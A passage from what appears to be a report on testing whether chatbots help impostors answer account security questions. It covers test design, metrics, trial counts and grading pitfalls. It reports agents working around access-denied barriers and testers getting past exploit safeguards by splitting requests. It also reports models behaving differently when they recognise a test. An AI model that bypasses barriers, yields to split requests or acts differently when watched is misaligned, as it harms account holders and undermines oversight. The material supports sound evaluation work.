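Anthropic's longer test conversations are more relevant. An older Claude model plays a user with a persona and goals written by policy experts, and gradually steers the conversation towards something harmful. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did worse than the previous model on tracking and surveillance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a decline in the same area. Reviewers noticed that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The first habit would be worse for Nora, because her attacker may need only one reply. However, an impostor wants a fact about her past and doesn't need to follow her movements, so a model could do well on the surveillance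 tests and still reveal which school she went to.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two results relevant to agents. In simulated workplaces with email and messaging, GPT-6 Astra disclosed data it should have withheld at a rate of 4.3%, compared with 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Instructions to get the user's approval before certain actions reduced Sol's rate to 8.8% but left Astra's almost unchanged, at 4.5%. In a second test, the agent met a barrier such as an access-denied error. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

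A recovery page is a similar barrier, so the 19% figure is another reason for the agent's software to pause the task there. OpenAI deliberately made the workplace tasks difficult, and the barriers were mostly in low-stakes situations, so neither result shows how often agents fail in ordinary use or what they do at an identity check.

### Designing a test of this misuse

Using invented people avoids most of the ethical difficulty that Carlini and colleagues saw in testing this attack. Testers can make up a Nora Field with a school, a first pet and a mother called Ruth Calder, then write a reunion notice, a wedding notice and some forum posts. They should also write pages about a second Nora Field, since many real errors come from people sharing a name.

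For each fact, the testers decide whether one page states it, two pages together imply it or no page contains it. They use the facts that no page contains to measure how often the model guesses correctly. They also write down the stored answers in advance and give them to a simulated verifier, a simple program that takes the place of a real bank by asking the questions and limiting the number of attempts.

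Testers can put the planted pages in a private search index, mixed with copies of ordinary web pages. This keeps the false records out of other people's searches and lets the testers repeat the test with the same material. They can then test a smaller group of consenting volunteers, like those in *Profiling for Pennies*, to see whether the results hold for real people.

Each attack needs a matching innocent request for the same fact about the same subject. If the attacker is a stranger who wants Ruth's maiden name for Nora's bank, the innocent user might be a family historian. The two requests should be similar in length and tone, or a model could pass just by reacting to urgency. Some tests of contextual integrity use pairs like these.

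Testers can then vary three conditions.

| Condition | Settings | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Visible in the conversation or hidden | Whether the model uses evidence of a check |
| Web search | On or off | Whether the model looks the answer up or recalls it |
| Questions | One, or a series in separate conversations | Whether the provider's system connects related requests |

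The three conditions have eight combinations. Each combination has an attack version and an innocent version, so the test has 16 groups. With 300 trials per group, that makes 4,800 trials.

When the check is hidden from the model, an attacker's request can be identical to an innocent one. Any difference in how the model treats identical requests is chance, so these trials measure only how exposed the facts are. Trials with search off have to use the volunteers, because a model can't know anything about an invented person without searching.

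Cyberattack testing suggests that a model's responses will depend on whether requests reveal their purpose and whether the task is split into smaller requests. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help exploit known software flaws. Anthropic reports that its safeguards blocked requests that revealed this objective. In ten sessions, the testers instead split the work into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, but each time a weaker model had to supply the critical steps.

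OpenAI already tests its models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. It also runs these tests with a safeguard that combines signals from different conversations. Testers could do the same with five questions about Nora.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers supplied | Share of attack requests in which the reply contains the stored answer | Overlooking hints that narrow the choice |
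| Simulated checks passed | Share of checks the attacker passes using the model's replies | Ignoring the verifier's limit on attempts |
| Gain over a search engine | Pass rate with the model minus pass rate with an ordinary search engine | Ignoring time and cost |
| Innocent requests refused | Share of innocent users who get no useful help | Counting good recovery advice as a refusal |
| Turns until the model notices | Number of user messages before the model changes what it gives | Leaving out series in which it never notices |

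The second measure counts leaks that the first one misses. If the model rules out two of Nora's four possible birthplaces, it hasn't supplied the answer, but an attacker with two attempts will pass. The simulated attacker should therefore use whatever he has learned from the replies and enter his best guesses.

To measure the gain over a search engine, testers can randomly assign each subject to someone using the model or someone using search, since nobody can research the same subject from scratch twice. If the model group passes 70 of 100 checks and the search group passes 40 of 100, the gain is 30 percentage points. If both groups pass 70, the gain is zero, but the model may still help an attacker by saving time. If search takes ten minutes per check and the model takes 30 seconds, an attacker using the model could try 20 times as many people in a day.

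The last measure is easy to report misleadingly. Suppose a model notices the pattern in 60 of 100 series, after three questions on average, and never notices it in the other 40. That average makes the model look quick because it leaves out the 40 failures. It is better to report the share of series in which the model had noticed by the first question, the second and so on. The model should get credit only if it also stops supplying answers.

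### How many trials are enough

If a model gives no correct answers in 300 independent attacks, the test still can't rule out a failure rate of about 1% at 95% confidence. If the model gives a correct answer with probability p in each attack, the probability of getting none in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 10,000 people would get about 100 correct answers.

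If a model has no failures in a test, the upper limit on its true failure rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of attacks. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attacks without a failure. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 2%, testers need about 2,300 attacks on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

These calculations assume the trials are independent. If testers try ten wordings on each of 30 subjects, they have 300 trials, but a model that protects Nora against one wording may well protect her against all ten. If the ten results for each subject are always the same, the test is equivalent to only 30 independent trials, and a failure rate of almost 10% is still possible. Adding subjects is therefore usually more useful than adding wordings.

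An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. OpenAI allows for this in some of its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The model passes only if it resists every attempt in a series.

No statistical calculation covers situations that the test leaves out. In one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-6 Astra never attacked the planted targets that would have let it cheat. OpenAI still warned that this didn't show the model would respect every limit in real use.

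### Why innocent requests belong in the score

This invented example shows four models, each tested on 300 attacks in which the identity check is visible and 300 innocent requests for the same facts. When a model tries to answer, it finds the right fact 80% of the time.

| Model's behaviour | Correct answers given to attackers | Innocent requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 240 (80%) | 0 (0%) |
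| Refuses half of all requests at random | 120 (40%) | 150 (50%) |
| Refuses everything | 0 (0%) | 300 (100%) |
| Uses the context | 15 (5%) | 12 (4%) |

The model that refuses everything is the safest if judged only on attacks, but the last column shows that it is useless to family historians and everyone else. The random model halves the number of leaks, but it refuses attackers and innocent users equally often, and only the last model distinguishes between them.

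Testers have to decide for each kind of innocent user what counts as a refusal. Advice about account recovery would be useless to the historian but may be the best reply to Nora when she is locked out.

### How the results can mislead

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, they found evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. For three earlier models, the figures were between 32% and 36%. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed.

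A model that detects a test might be more careful because its answers may be graded, or it might give out Nora's school freely because she doesn't exist. Testers can estimate the effect by running the same requests in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test, and comparing how often the model discloses the answer. The comparison will show little if both versions already look artificial to the model.

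Testing with invented people can also make a model look safer than it is. If nobody has planted a page about Nora's school, a model that tries to answer will find nothing, and a careless grader may count this as protecting her. The innocent requests show what the model can find. Suppose it answers 40 of 100 questions correctly for historians and 20 of the same 100 for attackers. The leak rate looks like 20%, but attackers got half as many correct answers as historians did.

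When a model gives a wrong answer, graders may make the opposite mistake and count any specific reply as help for the attacker. Gizmodo (2026) describes ChatGPT giving out a journalist's old address and old phone number. The address would be the wrong answer to a question about where the journalist lives now, but it may be the right answer to one about a former address. A program should therefore compare each answer with the one stored for that question. The grader can record separately whether the model tried to help, since a model that gives a wrong answer may find the right one later.

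A grader can also misjudge the request itself. OpenAI investigated a low score for hateful content in its GPT-5.5 tests and traced it to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. Anthropic grades strictly to see more kinds of failure, so some replies it flags discourage drug use but include too much practical detail. People should read a sample of the graded conversations before anyone relies on the totals.

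Testers also need to know which model replied. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's apps sent flagged prompts meant for Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so a tester who read only the answers could attribute Opus 4.8's caution to Fable 5. Developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal instead, unless they had turned on a fallback. A test of the model alone therefore doesn't show how the finished product will behave.

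Results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November, about ten weeks after Anthropic published Fable 5.1's results. The tests change too. Anthropic had updated its tracking and surveillance tests by the time it released Claude Sonnet 5 in June, and OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards generally aren't comparable. To tell whether a new model is better, testers should run the old and new models on the same version of the test, and repeat the test whenever the provider changes the search tool or system prompt.

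### Consent and publication

Testers should tell volunteers which facts they will look for and let them withdraw. Volunteers can't consent for other people, though. Ruth's maiden name is a fact about both her and her daughter, so testers working with a real family would need her agreement too. A reunion notice may also name a whole class.

If an answer still protects an account, the volunteer should change the security question or replace it with another form of check before taking part. The testers' file of names and correct answers would be valuable to a thief, so they should store it securely and delete it when they finish scoring. They also need to check whether the chatbot's provider keeps the conversations or uses them for training. Invented subjects need care too, because a made-up name and town may match a real person.

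Testers then have to decide how much to publish. Sherman printed his exchanges with Gemini and ChatGPT in full, including the names of the people-search sites. Readers could judge the replies, and a determined stalker could learn little from them that he couldn't find with a search engine. Publishing a list of prompts that had got a particular model to answer security questions about a stranger would be riskier.

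Testers can publish the design, the number of trials and the results for each type of fact, but send the exact prompts privately to the provider so that it can fix the problem. They could also share the prompts privately with researchers who need them to reproduce the results. Keeping the prompts off the public web makes it less likely that a later model will score well because it saw them in training. Testers should keep the innocent requests private too, because an attacker could use any that reliably get an answer as cover stories.
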